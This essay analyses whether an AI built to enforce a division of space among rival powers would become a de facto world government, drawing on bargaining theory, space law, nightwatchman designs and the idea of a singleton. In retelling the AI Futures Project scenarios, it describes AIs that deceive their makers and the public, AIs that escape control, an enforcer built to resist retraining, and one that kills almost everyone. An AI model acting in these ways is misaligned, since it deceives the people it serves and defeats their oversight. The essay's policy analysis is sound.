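# Treaty-enforcing AI as a de facto world government

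## Why a division of space would need an enforcer

Several writers on the long-term future suggest that rival powers agree on who may use which stars before anyone sets out for them, and that a very capable AI then enforce the treaty. The idea draws on the theory of why states fight. But an AI able to hold great powers to a treaty might also govern them in other ways.

Suppose two powers, A and B, will both be able within a few years to launch probes, uncrewed craft that can settle other star systems and build more probes there. Both governments would rather split the stars than race for them, since a race would be wasteful and might end in war, and their negotiators have found a split that both sides find acceptable. But neither side trusts the other to keep to it. If B launched early, its probes could reach A's stars before A had sent any, and B fears the same of A.

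### What there is to divide

The nearest resource worth competing for is the Sun, which gives off about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from it. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) that a country or company that seized the solar system's unowned resources could outgrow and dominate its rivals without any military action.

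Yet the Sun is one of more than a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, and a fast enough craft could also reach other galaxies. MacAskill therefore holds that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. Those resources will also last longer. According to *Space governance*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Earth will probably become uninhabitable within about a billion years, while stars will be able to support life for tens of thousands of times longer.

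Probes that copy themselves would make the division of space a practical question, because Earth would not have to send a separate expedition to each star. If every probe builds two more at its destination and those do the same, forty rounds of doubling yield about a trillion probes, more than the number of stars in the Milky Way. A small first launch could therefore decide who holds most of what anyone will ever hold, and 80,000 Hours adds that this might be very hard to reverse. Nobody has built such a probe, and 80,000 Hours calls the scenario speculative, but it knows of no physical law, cost or time limit that rules it out.

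A division here means an agreement, made before expansion, on who may use which stars or galaxies. There are enough for everyone. MacAskill remarks of the wealth from advanced AI that a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie is better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole, and most governments would presumably think the same about galaxies. The harder problem is making sure they keep to the agreement afterwards.

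### The commitment problem

War is expensive, and that makes it puzzling. Whatever two states are fighting over, they could in principle split it in line with their chances of winning and save themselves the cost of the fight. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational leaders sometimes miss that bargain, and found two explanations. One is private information: each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. The other applies even when nobody has any secrets. A deal that all sides prefer can fail because none of them can bind itself to keep it later, and this is a commitment problem. (Some disputes seem to fail because the prize will not split. Powell (2006) argues that those are commitment problems underneath, and stars split easily in any case.)

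Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than fight face to face. So both would gain from leaving each other alone, but with no sheriff in town, neither has reason to believe the other's promise to do so.

The same ranking applies to both A and B. In the table, 4 is a power's best outcome and 1 is its worst. The first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's.

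| | B keeps the division | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the division | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A launches early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by launching early whether B keeps the division (4 rather than 3) or also launches early (2 rather than 1). B reasons the same way, so both launch early and each gets 2, when each would have got 3 if both had kept the division. Spies and frank conversation would not help, because each side already fully understands the other's incentives.

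Repetition often sustains cooperation in games like this, because a player who cheats in one round can be punished in the next. Fearon points out that this cannot help the gunslingers, because the one who trusts wrongly may not survive to the next round. By contrast, MacAskill thinks the United States and China could hold each other to yearly limits on new power stations, because each could respond to a violation the following year. A power that loses the stars to a rival's probes has no later chance to respond.

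How strong does the temptation have to be before no deal can survive? Fearon gives the condition in algebra, and it carries over to space with little change. Let the whole prize be worth 1, and let the agreement give A a share *x*. If A moves first, A can expect to end up with a share *f*. If B moves first, A can expect only *s*. Breaking the deal costs A an amount *a* and costs B an amount *b*. A will keep the deal only if *x* is at least *f* − *a*, and B will keep it only if *x* is at most *s* + *b*. Some value of *x* satisfies both of them only when

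*f* − *s* ≤ *a* + *b*

A division can hold only if the advantage of going first is no greater than the two sides' combined losses from breaking the deal. Suppose, for illustration, that whoever launches first can expect nine-tenths of the reachable stars, and that each side would lose the equivalent of one-tenth by breaking the deal. A and B will then each hold back only for a share of at least eight-tenths. Two shares that large add up to more than the whole, so no division can hold, however fair it is.

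The head start could well be that valuable. Two fleets that leave the same solar system at the same speed reach every star in the order they left, so a one-week lead on Earth is a one-week lead everywhere. If holding a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering it, a week may be enough. A later, faster probe could overtake an earlier one, which weakens this argument but does not defeat it.

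Fearon doubted that history offers many pure cases of this kind. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not reason that somebody was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. After all, they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought that first-strike advantages usually contribute to war by shrinking the set of workable deals, which makes other causes of war worse. That is a good reason not to treat the table as a prediction. But the stars, unlike the land that states were disputing in 1914, have no owners or defenders.

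Fearon describes another difficulty, which would persist after the launch. Territory is often a source of military power, so a side that gains some through a concession can use it to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, in large part because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. Star systems would supply far more energy and materials than any island, and if A's share developed faster than B's, A might think a few centuries later that it could easily break a split that was fair at the signing. Whatever enforced the division would therefore have to keep doing so long after the signing.

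### Where treaties fall short

Governments usually answer such problems with a treaty, and space already has one. The Outer Space Treaty came into force in 1967 and has more than a hundred parties. Article II, as published by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, bars states from appropriating any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. On a plain reading, this outlaws the land grab that A and B fear. If the division they want amounts to ownership, the treaty outlaws that too, and they would have to amend or replace it.

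The treaty is much vaguer about companies. MacAskill notes that nobody has settled which private uses of space resources would violate it, and a 2015 US law provides for property rights in such resources for American citizens and firms. In Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* he sees two ways forward. Governments could agree that the treaty makes de facto grabs illegal. Or they could assume that the present regime will break down once space becomes valuable enough, and work out in advance how to allocate it. A negotiated division is an example of the second approach.

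The larger gap is enforcement, because the treaty created no police force. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Outer Space Treaty*, explains that states may visit one another's stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. But nobody could visit a probe halfway to another star. The law firm Ashurst finds that the treaty has no procedure for resolving disputes. The Liability Convention of 1972 is the only space treaty that has one, a claims commission for damage caused by space objects. States can also leave easily. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* records that a withdrawal takes effect one year after written notice and that amendments bind only the states that accept them. B could give notice, wait a year, and launch without breaching the treaty.

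However, no state openly broke the treaty in its first fifty years, even without police to enforce it, and *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) calls the treaty system the only set of rules that spacefaring nations universally and consistently observe. That record comes from decades in which nobody could have gained much by seizing a celestial body, so states gave up very little by complying.

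In the worked example, an even split gives each side 0.5, while launching first brings a net 0.8. For the split to hold, each power must expect a penalty for cheating worth at least 0.3 of the entire prize. If the prize is most of the reachable universe, trade embargoes, frozen assets and lost prestige would be far too small. An effective penalty would have to stop the probe or take back what it had settled. The injured party cannot recall a probe that its rival has launched, and if a court ruled in A's favour ten years later, the probe would already be several light-years away.

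Governments rarely plan for the far future, which may make an enforcer less necessary. 80,000 Hours suggests that they discount distant gains so steeply that they might readily agree on how to share out other star systems. Leaders who cared mainly about the next twenty years on Earth would value those systems less and fear sanctions more, so a division would be easier to agree on and probably easier to maintain for a while. But this offers little protection against a single government or company that does care about the far future and can afford a probe.

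All of this assumes that each side can detect the other's launches. Neither a treaty nor an enforcer would work against a launch that nobody noticed. But detection alone doesn't solve the problem, because once A learns that B has cheated, A's best reply is to launch as well.

### An AI built by both sides

The idea that AI might act as the enforcer grew out of worries about AI itself. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) discussed whether governments could regulate an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better successors. Sceptics said that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rules, and some pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman examined how regulating an intelligence explosion differs from nuclear counter-proliferation.

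Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained why an AI treaty would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch both very closely throughout every participating country. Punishment might also fail, because a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion could become strong enough to withstand sanctions. A launched probe creates the same difficulty. They also suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone from then on.

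In that version the sheriff works for the winner, and the rules cover the safe development of AI but don't mention space. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes an enforcer that serves several parties instead. Parties whose values differ, but who are willing to compromise, could jointly design AI systems that embody the compromise and give them the means to enforce it, including military force. The paper presents this as a possible solution to commitment problems, and a footnote cites Fearon, who lists such problems among the reasons rational agents might fight.

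B has little reason to trust A's promise, because A will decide later whether to keep it. So A and B build an AI whose goal is to uphold the agreement, and they examine it before arming it. Finnveden and colleagues expect that developers could test such a system in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones, and might even read its reasoning directly, which is impossible with a human official. Once the system is running, A's future wishes matter much less. It removes the top payoff in the table, so keeping the division becomes the best either side can do.

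Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal, and Finnveden and colleagues claim only that people could probably learn to, given enough time and effort. They call the whole suggestion speculative and think getting rivals to agree to it would be much harder than paying for it. Sandler judges that no spacefaring nation would accept supranational supervision of its activities in space, even though the measures Sandler discusses are far milder than an armed AI with authority over every launch site. Until the AI works, A and B would also still have to trust each other not to launch, so building it would limit the commitment problem to the construction period but not eliminate it.

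It also matters that the powers build one machine together. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that the power to make binding commitments can worsen conflict by letting several parties lock in incompatible demands. If A and B each built an AI irrevocably bound to claim 60 per cent of the stars, the two machines would be committed to a fight that neither government wanted.

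An enforcer is an AI with the job and the means of making all parties keep to a division of space. Its code is the set of rules it upholds, including any rule for changing the rules. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes AI of roughly human ability, but an enforcer for the stars would more likely be a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. In one proposal, every probe would carry a copy of the enforcer, called a "nightwatchman".

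Finnveden and colleagues reach a similar picture by asking what an institution with unchallenged military and economic dominance would have to control to stay dominant. Their short list includes unauthorised space travel, because anyone who got away could build a rival civilisation out of the institution's reach. An enforcer of the division would guard the same launch sites for a different reason, but it would need much the same strength. It must be able to find a forbidden launch on A's territory and stop it over the objections of A's government and army, and do the same to B. An AI that can overrule a great power about a launch could, on different instructions, overrule it about a border, an election or a tax, and perhaps about anything else.

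## How an AI could enforce the division across light-years

Nobody has yet designed an enforcer in engineering detail. The proposals are scenarios and essays, and they disagree about where the enforcer should be located, how much it should monitor and whether it should be armed. A simple case helps to compare them. Someone on B's side, at home or in a distant colony, is preparing to send a probe to a star that belongs to A. The enforcer has to detect this in time and be able to respond.

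### One enforcer at home

In the simplest design, both powers build a single machine together. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed AI forecasts, includes such a machine, called Consensus-1, in two fictional scenarios.

It first appeared in AI 2027, which the group published in 2025. In the happier of that scenario's two endings, the United States and China each depend on a superintelligence by July 2028. The American one, Safer-4, does what its makers want, while the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, secretly doesn't care about China. DeepCent-2 offers Safer-4 a deal in which Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space, because America is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The scenario gives no figure for "most", but DeepCent-2 is willing to let America overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few extra per cent.

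The two AIs don't trust each other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty regardless of later orders or attempts to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. The two countries replace their old chips with these at the same pace, under inspection, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. The Chinese government and the public know only about a decoy treaty, which promises peace and also relies on Consensus-1.

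Consensus-1 gets its power from those chips. By then AIs direct much of both countries' industry and a growing share of their weapons. Once a large majority of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, either government would have to win a civil war before it could attack the other, so the two AIs don't need to find every chip.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which three AIs divide space between them. Deep-2, which controls a large part of China's military technology, gets 50 per cent. Agent-4, an American system that escaped from its makers and now runs in more than a dozen other countries, gets 25 per cent. Elara-3 holds the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 and Agent-4 know they would probably lose a war, but Elara-3 would rather give up stars than risk one. Most governments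 never learn that humanity has lost three-quarters of space. They sign a treaty on AI arms control, and only the top of the American government knows that Consensus-1 will also enforce the split.

This version of Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year, so the parties need a worldwide inspection system before they have an enforcer. In the meantime they shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the chips that remain. Intelligence agencies try to keep hidden computing power below 5 per cent of the total, and the United States watches for secret biological weapons. A "speed limit" on AI development replaces the outright ban only at the end of 2028. The treaty could collapse at any point during that year, and Deep-2 and Agent-4 keep a plan for seizing power in case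 it does.

Once Consensus-1 is running, it should handle the test case easily as long as B's probe is still on Earth. An AI that runs on most of the computers in B's factories would probably detect the probe being built and could halt the work. But neither scenario explains how the AI would enforce the division of the stars after the ships have left. The later one says only that the AI acts as an impartial arbiter in the decades that follow.

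A single hostile AI that escaped into space could defeat an enforcer that stayed at home. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that police forces, armies and governments might control the defensive AIs and have no mandate to settle space. The escaped AI could gather resources there undisturbed and build, for example, an enormous laser. AI 2027 guesses that a fully automated robot economy would double in about a year. At that rate, an escaped AI that began with a millionth of the enforcer's industry would catch up in twenty years if the enforcer's industry did not grow. A central enforcer would therefore have to stop every unauthorised launch or expand into space itself.

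Two appearances in fiction are weak evidence that real rivals would choose such a machine. They aren't independent either, since the later scenario borrowed the idea from AI 2027 after its writer tried an ending without it and ran into problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote both, finds the later scenario's rush to a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. In AI 2027's darker ending, both governments believe that Consensus-1 wants their nations to flourish, but it serves the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

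### Punishment at the speed of light

Suppose Consensus-1 has done its work well and both powers have settled their shares. Some of B's colonists in the Andromeda galaxy then seize a star that belongs to A, while the enforcer is still in the solar system, about 2.5 million light-years away.

Light from the event takes 2.5 million years to arrive, so the enforcer can't know about it any sooner. If it responds at once, its fleet needs at least another 2.5 million years to get there. More generally, if the violation happens *d* light-years away and the fleet travels at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the response arrives

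*d* + *d*/*v*

years after the violation. Nothing travels faster than light, so *v* is at most 1 and the wait is at least 2*d*.

| Place of the violation | Distance in light-years | News arrives after | Earliest possible response | Response at half the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4 | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Edge of the Milky Way | 25,000 | 25,000 years | 50,000 years | 75,000 years |
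| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | 7.5 million years |

The delay alone would not ruin deterrence, because 5 million years is a tiny fraction of the time a star can be used. A patient thief who was certain to lose the star after that would gain very little by taking it. But the thief could spend those 5 million years preparing. Even at Alpha Centauri, the thief's industry would grow 256-fold in the eight years before the first ship arrived if it doubled every year. The enforcer would also have to decide how large a fleet to send based on outdated news.

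Defence dominance, the condition in which a star system is much easier to hold than to conquer, would make this worse. It lets neighbours live side by side without much fear, but it also protects anyone who has seized a system and fortified it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) adds that the inhabitants of neighbouring galaxies would have little reason to volunteer for a war that would use up many resources, and would rather strengthen their own defences.

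Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the sailing time from England to Australia in the nineteenth century, but a message to the nearest star takes about sixteen times as long. Nobody knows how quickly political cohesion fades as delays grow, and AIs with fixed goals might do better than colonial governors. But that would be a reason to put a reliable AI in the colony, where it wouldn't have to wait for orders.

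### A nightwatchman on every probe

The AI Futures Project returned to the subject with *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on space governance suggests in passing that a nightwatchman aboard each probe could stop the colony from seizing other people's stars. Forethought turned that remark into a design in August. The term "nightwatchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects property, enforces contracts and defends its people against attack.

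No probe may leave the solar system without a nightwatchman aboard. Forethought accepts that this could mean delaying the first launches until people have thought carefully about the nightwatchman's design and code. The delay would also give scientists time to learn which dangers it must guard against. The rule covers even probes that threaten nobody, such as very slow ones or ones that can't copy themselves, because nobody knows how capable a probe must be to win a race for the stars. Forethought warns against sending probes first and nightwatchmen later, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower its nightwatchman.

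Somebody has to enforce this rule by checking every launch site in the solar system and stopping any craft that tries to leave without its nightwatchman. This is much the same job that Consensus-1 would do. A strong authority is therefore still needed at home, with the nightwatchmen taking over beyond its reach.

In the new colony, the nightwatchman must keep a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals completely. This should be easy on the first day, because the probe is the only machine in the system, but it gets harder as the colony grows. Thirty doublings would multiply the colony's industry about a billion times, and a nightwatchman that stayed the size it was on landing would be tiny by comparison. It would have to take a share of that growth or build its own controls into everyone else's machines. Forethought suggests it might monitor the build-up of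 industry and the creation of new superintelligences. Each new superintelligence would have to be either loyal to the nightwatchman or unable to interfere with it.

Enforcement would require a great deal of surveillance. The nightwatchman has to detect attempts to build superweapons, to send out spacecraft and to blind or disable it. Forethought thinks it plausible that the nightwatchman would have to monitor every large industrial facility in the system. It would probably also audit how colonists use their computers, either directly or through a delegate it trusts. It might not need to monitor ordinary people if only heavy industry can produce a dangerous probe, but that depends on technology nobody has developed yet. Forethought would also let the strictness vary with the stakes, so enforcement could miss a few tax evaders but would have to prevent every experiment that might destroy the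 universe.

When colonists want to settle the next star, the nightwatchman lets their probe leave only if it carries a copy of the nightwatchman. The probe must also obey any rules against racing, which might limit how much energy settlers burn for a little extra speed. In the test case, the nightwatchman in B's colony would find the probe under construction, see that its target belonged to A, and stop it before launch without needing to ask Earth. Once a lawful probe reached its destination, the copy aboard would start the same work there.

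Colonists could also choose to have the nightwatchmen enforce their contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to devote some resources to something that Andy in Andromeda values, and Andy agrees to run simulated copies of Earl in return. Earl may be unable to tell from a distance whether Andy's computers are running the copies. If Andy cheats, Earl might keep up his side of the deal for two million years before finding out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers and make him run the copies. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen might collect taxes for public goods, such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

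The code may need to change, so Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to accept new rules from "legitimate authorities", for example after a vote or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe. If Earth called a vote that included Andromeda, the announcement, the returning ballots and the result would each take 2.5 million years to arrive. Different galaxies would live under different versions of the code for millions of years at a time. Each nightwatchman would also have to tell a genuine update from a forgery without checking with anyone. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages. Forethought expects to need few updates about physical dangers, because scientists will probably have identified them before the first probes leave.

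Forethought calls for enforcement that is 100 per cent reliable, though a footnote relaxes this to an expected number of failures well below one across all civilisations and the whole future. If each of the Milky Way's hundred billion or so stars had a nightwatchman with a one-in-a-million chance of ever failing, about 100,000 of them would fail. To bring the expected number below one, each nightwatchman's chance of failing would have to be less than one in a hundred billion. Forethought admits that nobody can build anything this reliable today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software might make it possible.

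For the division, though, some failures matter much more than others. A colony that escaped its nightwatchman deep inside settled territory would find every nearby star already occupied, and defence dominance would help the occupants keep it out. One that escaped at the edge of expansion would have empty stars in front of it and could take them unopposed. A handful of failures in the interior might cost A very little, while a single early failure at the frontier could cost it a great deal. (This applies only to theft. If a colony could destroy the universe, its location would hardly matter.)

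The nightwatchmen's workload also depends on the kind of division they uphold. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the AI 2040 supplement describes claims on space that people can sell, and discusses releasing 10 per cent of resources now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on. Under a staged release, the nightwatchmen would have to keep everyone away from stars that nobody yet owned. If claims could be sold, they would also need an up-to-date record of who owned what, although news of a sale on Earth would take years to reach even the nearest colony.

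Some rules would also require judgment. AI 2040 forbids slavery and torture everywhere, but a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a line from the AI 2040 supplement saying that an advanced superintelligence might need to think hard about exactly where the limits lie. A nightwatchman can check a probe for a copy of itself, but to decide whether a simulated mind is suffering, it would need answers to questions that philosophers have not settled.

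### A cap on what anyone may own

In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Jordan Stone worries that a powerful enough civilisation could destroy a galaxy, on purpose or by accident. Stone puts the probability that this is possible anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, depending on the day. If such a disaster requires huge amounts of energy, a law could prevent it by limiting the resources anyone may own. The limit would depend on the smallest amount that could cause the disaster, which might be one star system or a million. Only the enforcer could lawfully own enough to overpower somebody else.

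In principle, this enforcer has less to watch than a nightwatchman, because it counts stars rather than inspecting factories. But several owners could each stay under the limit and then pool their holdings. Stone therefore expects the enforcer to draw borders and oversee communications between civilisations, and admits that this is in deep tension with free will.

The enforcer would also need a lot of force. Suppose each owner is limited to one star system, and conquering a defended system takes ten times the defender's resources. The enforcer then needs ten systems' worth of resources to deal with one offender, and fifty if five owners join together. Because of the light delay, it can't keep all these resources in one place. If it stationed a reserve of fifty systems for every 450 owners, it would hold a tenth of all the stars. Stone thinks physics probably does favour the defender, which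 means the enforcer would need more resources, and acknowledges that it would be hard to spread its forces widely enough to respond quickly while keeping enough of them together to win.

Stone suggests that when nobody is breaking the law, the enforcer could spend these reserves on moral goods chosen in advance. A council might program and oversee the enforcer. Even so, Stone worries that the enforcer could become corrupt, that its values could drift, or that it could cause the disaster it exists to prevent.

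A cap would also rule out the kind of split in the Consensus-1 scenarios, because an owner of half the universe would far exceed any limit Stone has in mind. A and B could still divide the stars, but each would have to break up its share among many separate owners and prevent them from acting as one. Few great powers that expected to rule their shares as a single state would sign such a treaty.

Stone also considers doing without a special enforcer. Everyone would agree to act together against anyone who exceeded the limit, and each would have a selfish reason to do so, since an unchecked neighbour might dominate them all. But Stone expects that, among billions of civilisations with different values, some groups would repeatedly decide the limit was foolish and combine their resources.

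### A monitor that only raises the alarm

An enforcer might not need weapons if others will act on what it finds. Stone quotes a suggestion by Jacob Watts for a network of monitors built into the infrastructure of every civilisation. Each monitor would look for a short list of dangerous activities and instantly delete all other data. The network would have little power of its own, but it could alert others, who would decide what to do. Stone finds the idea practical, given very advanced technology, and expects that it could expose a dangerous project long before anyone began building the equipment for it.

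Governments could use something similar on Earth much sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes AI 2040, in which the United States and China move almost all their AI chips into data centres that both sides inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If inspectors found evidence of cheating, they could warn governments, which would have years to react and armies close enough to intervene.

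Over interstellar distances, the warning time may be shorter than the response time. If the nearest willing neighbour is four light-years away, help arrives at least eight years after the monitor sends its alarm. That might be soon enough to stop a weapon that takes a century to build, but it would probably be too late to stop a single probe if a colony can double its industry every year.

After the launch, nobody could catch the probe, but a radio warning could overtake it. A probe at 99 per cent of the speed of light takes about 101 years to travel 100 light-years, and a radio message takes 100. If A's people already lived at the target, they would have about a year's notice, which might be enough if defence is easier than attack. But an agreed division also gives A stars that nobody has reached yet, where no one could receive the warning.

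A colony might also destroy its monitor or feed it false information. Every monitor could send a regular all-clear, so that its neighbours treat silence as an alarm. The neighbours would still have to decide whether a missing signal meant treachery or a broken transmitter, and then whether to fight. If each waited for another to act first, the colony could break the treaty openly and go unpunished.

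### The powers each design needs

The table assumes that each design must protect a division of space and prevent any other harms its designers have in mind.

| Design | What it must see | What it must be able to stop | Force it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central enforcer (Consensus-1) | Nearly all advanced chips, AI training, secret weapons work and every launch site in the solar system | A rival AI, an attack by either power and any unauthorised launch | Control of most AI chips on both sides, and enough strength in space to defeat anyone who escapes |
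| Nightwatchman on every probe | Heavy industry, computer use, new AIs and departing craft in its own star system | Probes without a copy, other breaches of the code and attempts to disable it | Lasting superiority over the whole colony, at every settled star |
| Resource-cap enforcer | Who owns which stars, where the borders run and whether owners are combining | Any owner or group of owners that exceeds the limit | More than any likely coalition can muster, in reserves close enough to respond |
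| Alarm-only monitor | Preparations for a forbidden launch or weapon | Tampering with its own reports | None of its own, but it depends on strong neighbours who are close by and willing to act |

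## Whether the power to enforce amounts to world government

Three of the four designs need enough force to overrule a great power. Whether that would make the AI a world government depends partly on the definition.

### A single agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territorial allocation.

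Dividing up space is a form of territorial allocation. Bostrom also includes a race to colonise space among the problems that may have no solution while many independent agencies share the top level, and he cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson that predicts such a race if there is no singleton. The enforcer would therefore be doing a job that Bostrom had in mind for a singleton. That isn't enough to make it a singleton, because although Bostrom thinks every singleton can solve global coordination problems, something weaker might be able to solve this one.

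Bostrom's category of "singleton" is very wide, and a world government in the ordinary sense is only one type. The category includes a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligence that nobody can thwart. It doesn't require a central body. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who held them, as an agency.

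A world government can also lack the reach of a singleton. Bostrom says that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. At the end of the AI Futures Project's three-way scenario, for example, countries join a world government led by the United States, but two AIs outside its control own three-quarters of space. Consensus-1 sits above the government and arbitrates between the three owners.

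A hegemon is an actor strong enough to set terms for the others while they remain formally independent. If A were a hegemon, B would keep its flag, its courts and its seat at the United Nations, but would check with A before doing anything important. B and its allies might still be able to join together and end A's dominance. If they could never do so, A would have the first of Bostrom's two powers, even though B was still formally independent.

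An organisation could move up this scale without planning to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the first project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as people can. If that AI quickly designed a superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and seize the resources of space while blocking everyone else from doing so. Whether to hand the power back would be the project's own choice. Forethought calls such a project a de facto world government, even if it has no constitution, parliament or subjects who recognise it.

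This is speculative, and it depends on AI progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one place. Other countries might also stop the project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. But Forethought thinks these checks would be weaker against a group of governments, which would have more combined military power and might control the whole chip supply chain. An enforcer that A and B built together would have the same advantage, since few outsiders could resist it.

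### When a protector becomes a state

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its means, because he thought nobody could define it by its purposes. He described the state as a human community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory". He added that other people and institutions have a right to use force only as far as the state permits.

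On this definition, a body with a purpose as narrow as guarding stars could still be a state if it had the right kind of control over force. An enforcer in the solar system doesn't clearly have that control, because A's police would still arrest burglars on A's authority, without needing the AI's permission. An AI is also not a human community, although the governments that built it might count as one. In both Consensus-1 stories, the split of space is secret. Most people would never have heard of it and so couldn't regard it as legitimate, which means Consensus-1's use of force to uphold it would lack legitimacy.

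Nozick, whose "nightwatchman state" gave the probe design its name, asked how a state could arise if nobody set out to create one. He imagined people without a government who pay private agencies to protect them. Eventually, clients of two agencies quarrel, and the agencies disagree about who is right. One agency may keep winning such fights until the loser's clients leave it. Or each may win close to its own headquarters, so that people move or switch to the local one. Or the two may be so evenly matched that they tire of fighting and agree to obey a common judge. In all three cases, almost everyone in a given area ends up under one system of enforcement. Protection tends towards monopoly because an agency's value depends on its strength relative to its rivals, so the second-best agency is little use against a client of the best.

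Rival superintelligences design Consensus-1 to avoid fighting each other, so it has much the same origin as Nozick's common judge. Over interstellar distances, local monopolies are more likely, because an enforcer gets weaker farther from its base.

Nozick's dominant agency then stops outsiders from punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Because this leaves the outsiders less able to defend themselves, the agency owes them some protection in return. Nozick argues that this makes the agency a minimal state, even though people only wanted protection.

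The philosopher Ralf Bader, in *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state*, explains how this can happen without the agency claiming any special right. Everyone has the right to stop unfair punishment, but only the strongest agency can exercise that right against everybody else, which gives it a monopoly in fact but not in law. Bader notes that an agency that appeared from nowhere, with no clients, would be in the same position if it were strong enough. A newly switched-on AI could fit that description.

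Even so, Bader finds that the agency falls short of Weber's definition in three ways. It ignores disputes between people who aren't its clients, it tolerates outsiders whose methods it knows to be fair, and it doesn't claim to be the only source of permission to use force. Nozick himself called it only a "statelike entity".

An enforcer of the division would have to go further than Nozick's agency and impose new laws on people who never agreed to them. Bader concludes that a state without its subjects' consent may enforce only the duties they already have, such as the duty not to kill or steal. Suppose a third country, C, never signed the treaty and sends a probe to an empty star that the treaty gives to A. C has arguably stolen nothing, unless two other countries can turn a star that nobody has visited into property by signing a treaty. If the enforcer stops the probe, it is therefore imposing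 a new law on C. Governments do this all the time, but by Bader's standard Nozick's agency may not. Colonists born centuries after the signing would be in the same position as C.

### From enforcing to ruling

The case for saying that enforcement leads to supremacy, and supremacy to government, has five steps:

1. To enforce the division, the AI must be able to stop any party that breaks it, even a great power that resists.
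2. An AI that can do this can also defeat any attempt to remove it.
3. By controlling who may use which stars, it effectively controls a major feature of its domain.
4. It acts as a single agency.
5. A single agency with these powers is a world government.

If the first four steps hold, the enforcer is a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The fifth is needed to make it a government.

The first step holds for any enforcer that works alone. Sanctions would be too weak, so the AI has to use force. It might only have to seize a launch site rather than conquer A, but a determined government would send its army there, and the AI would then have to defeat that army or already control it. The first step doesn't apply to the alarm-only monitor, because it leaves the fighting to others.

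The second step is less secure. Suppose A and B each have a military strength of 40, and the larger force always wins. An enforcer with a strength of 50 could beat either alone, but together they would have 80 and could remove it. Removing it would not undermine the division between them, since neither has cheated the other if both want the arrangement to end. So an enforcer could do its job for A and B without being supreme over the two together.

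This gap almost closes when there are weaker parties to protect. Suppose C, with a strength of 5, is now a signatory too. If A and B decide to divide C's stars between them, the enforcer and C together must beat 80, so the enforcer needs more than 75. It must be able to win against any alliance except one that includes every party. Since all three countries combined have only 85, an enforcer that can protect C from A and B is nearly strong enough to defeat everyone at once.

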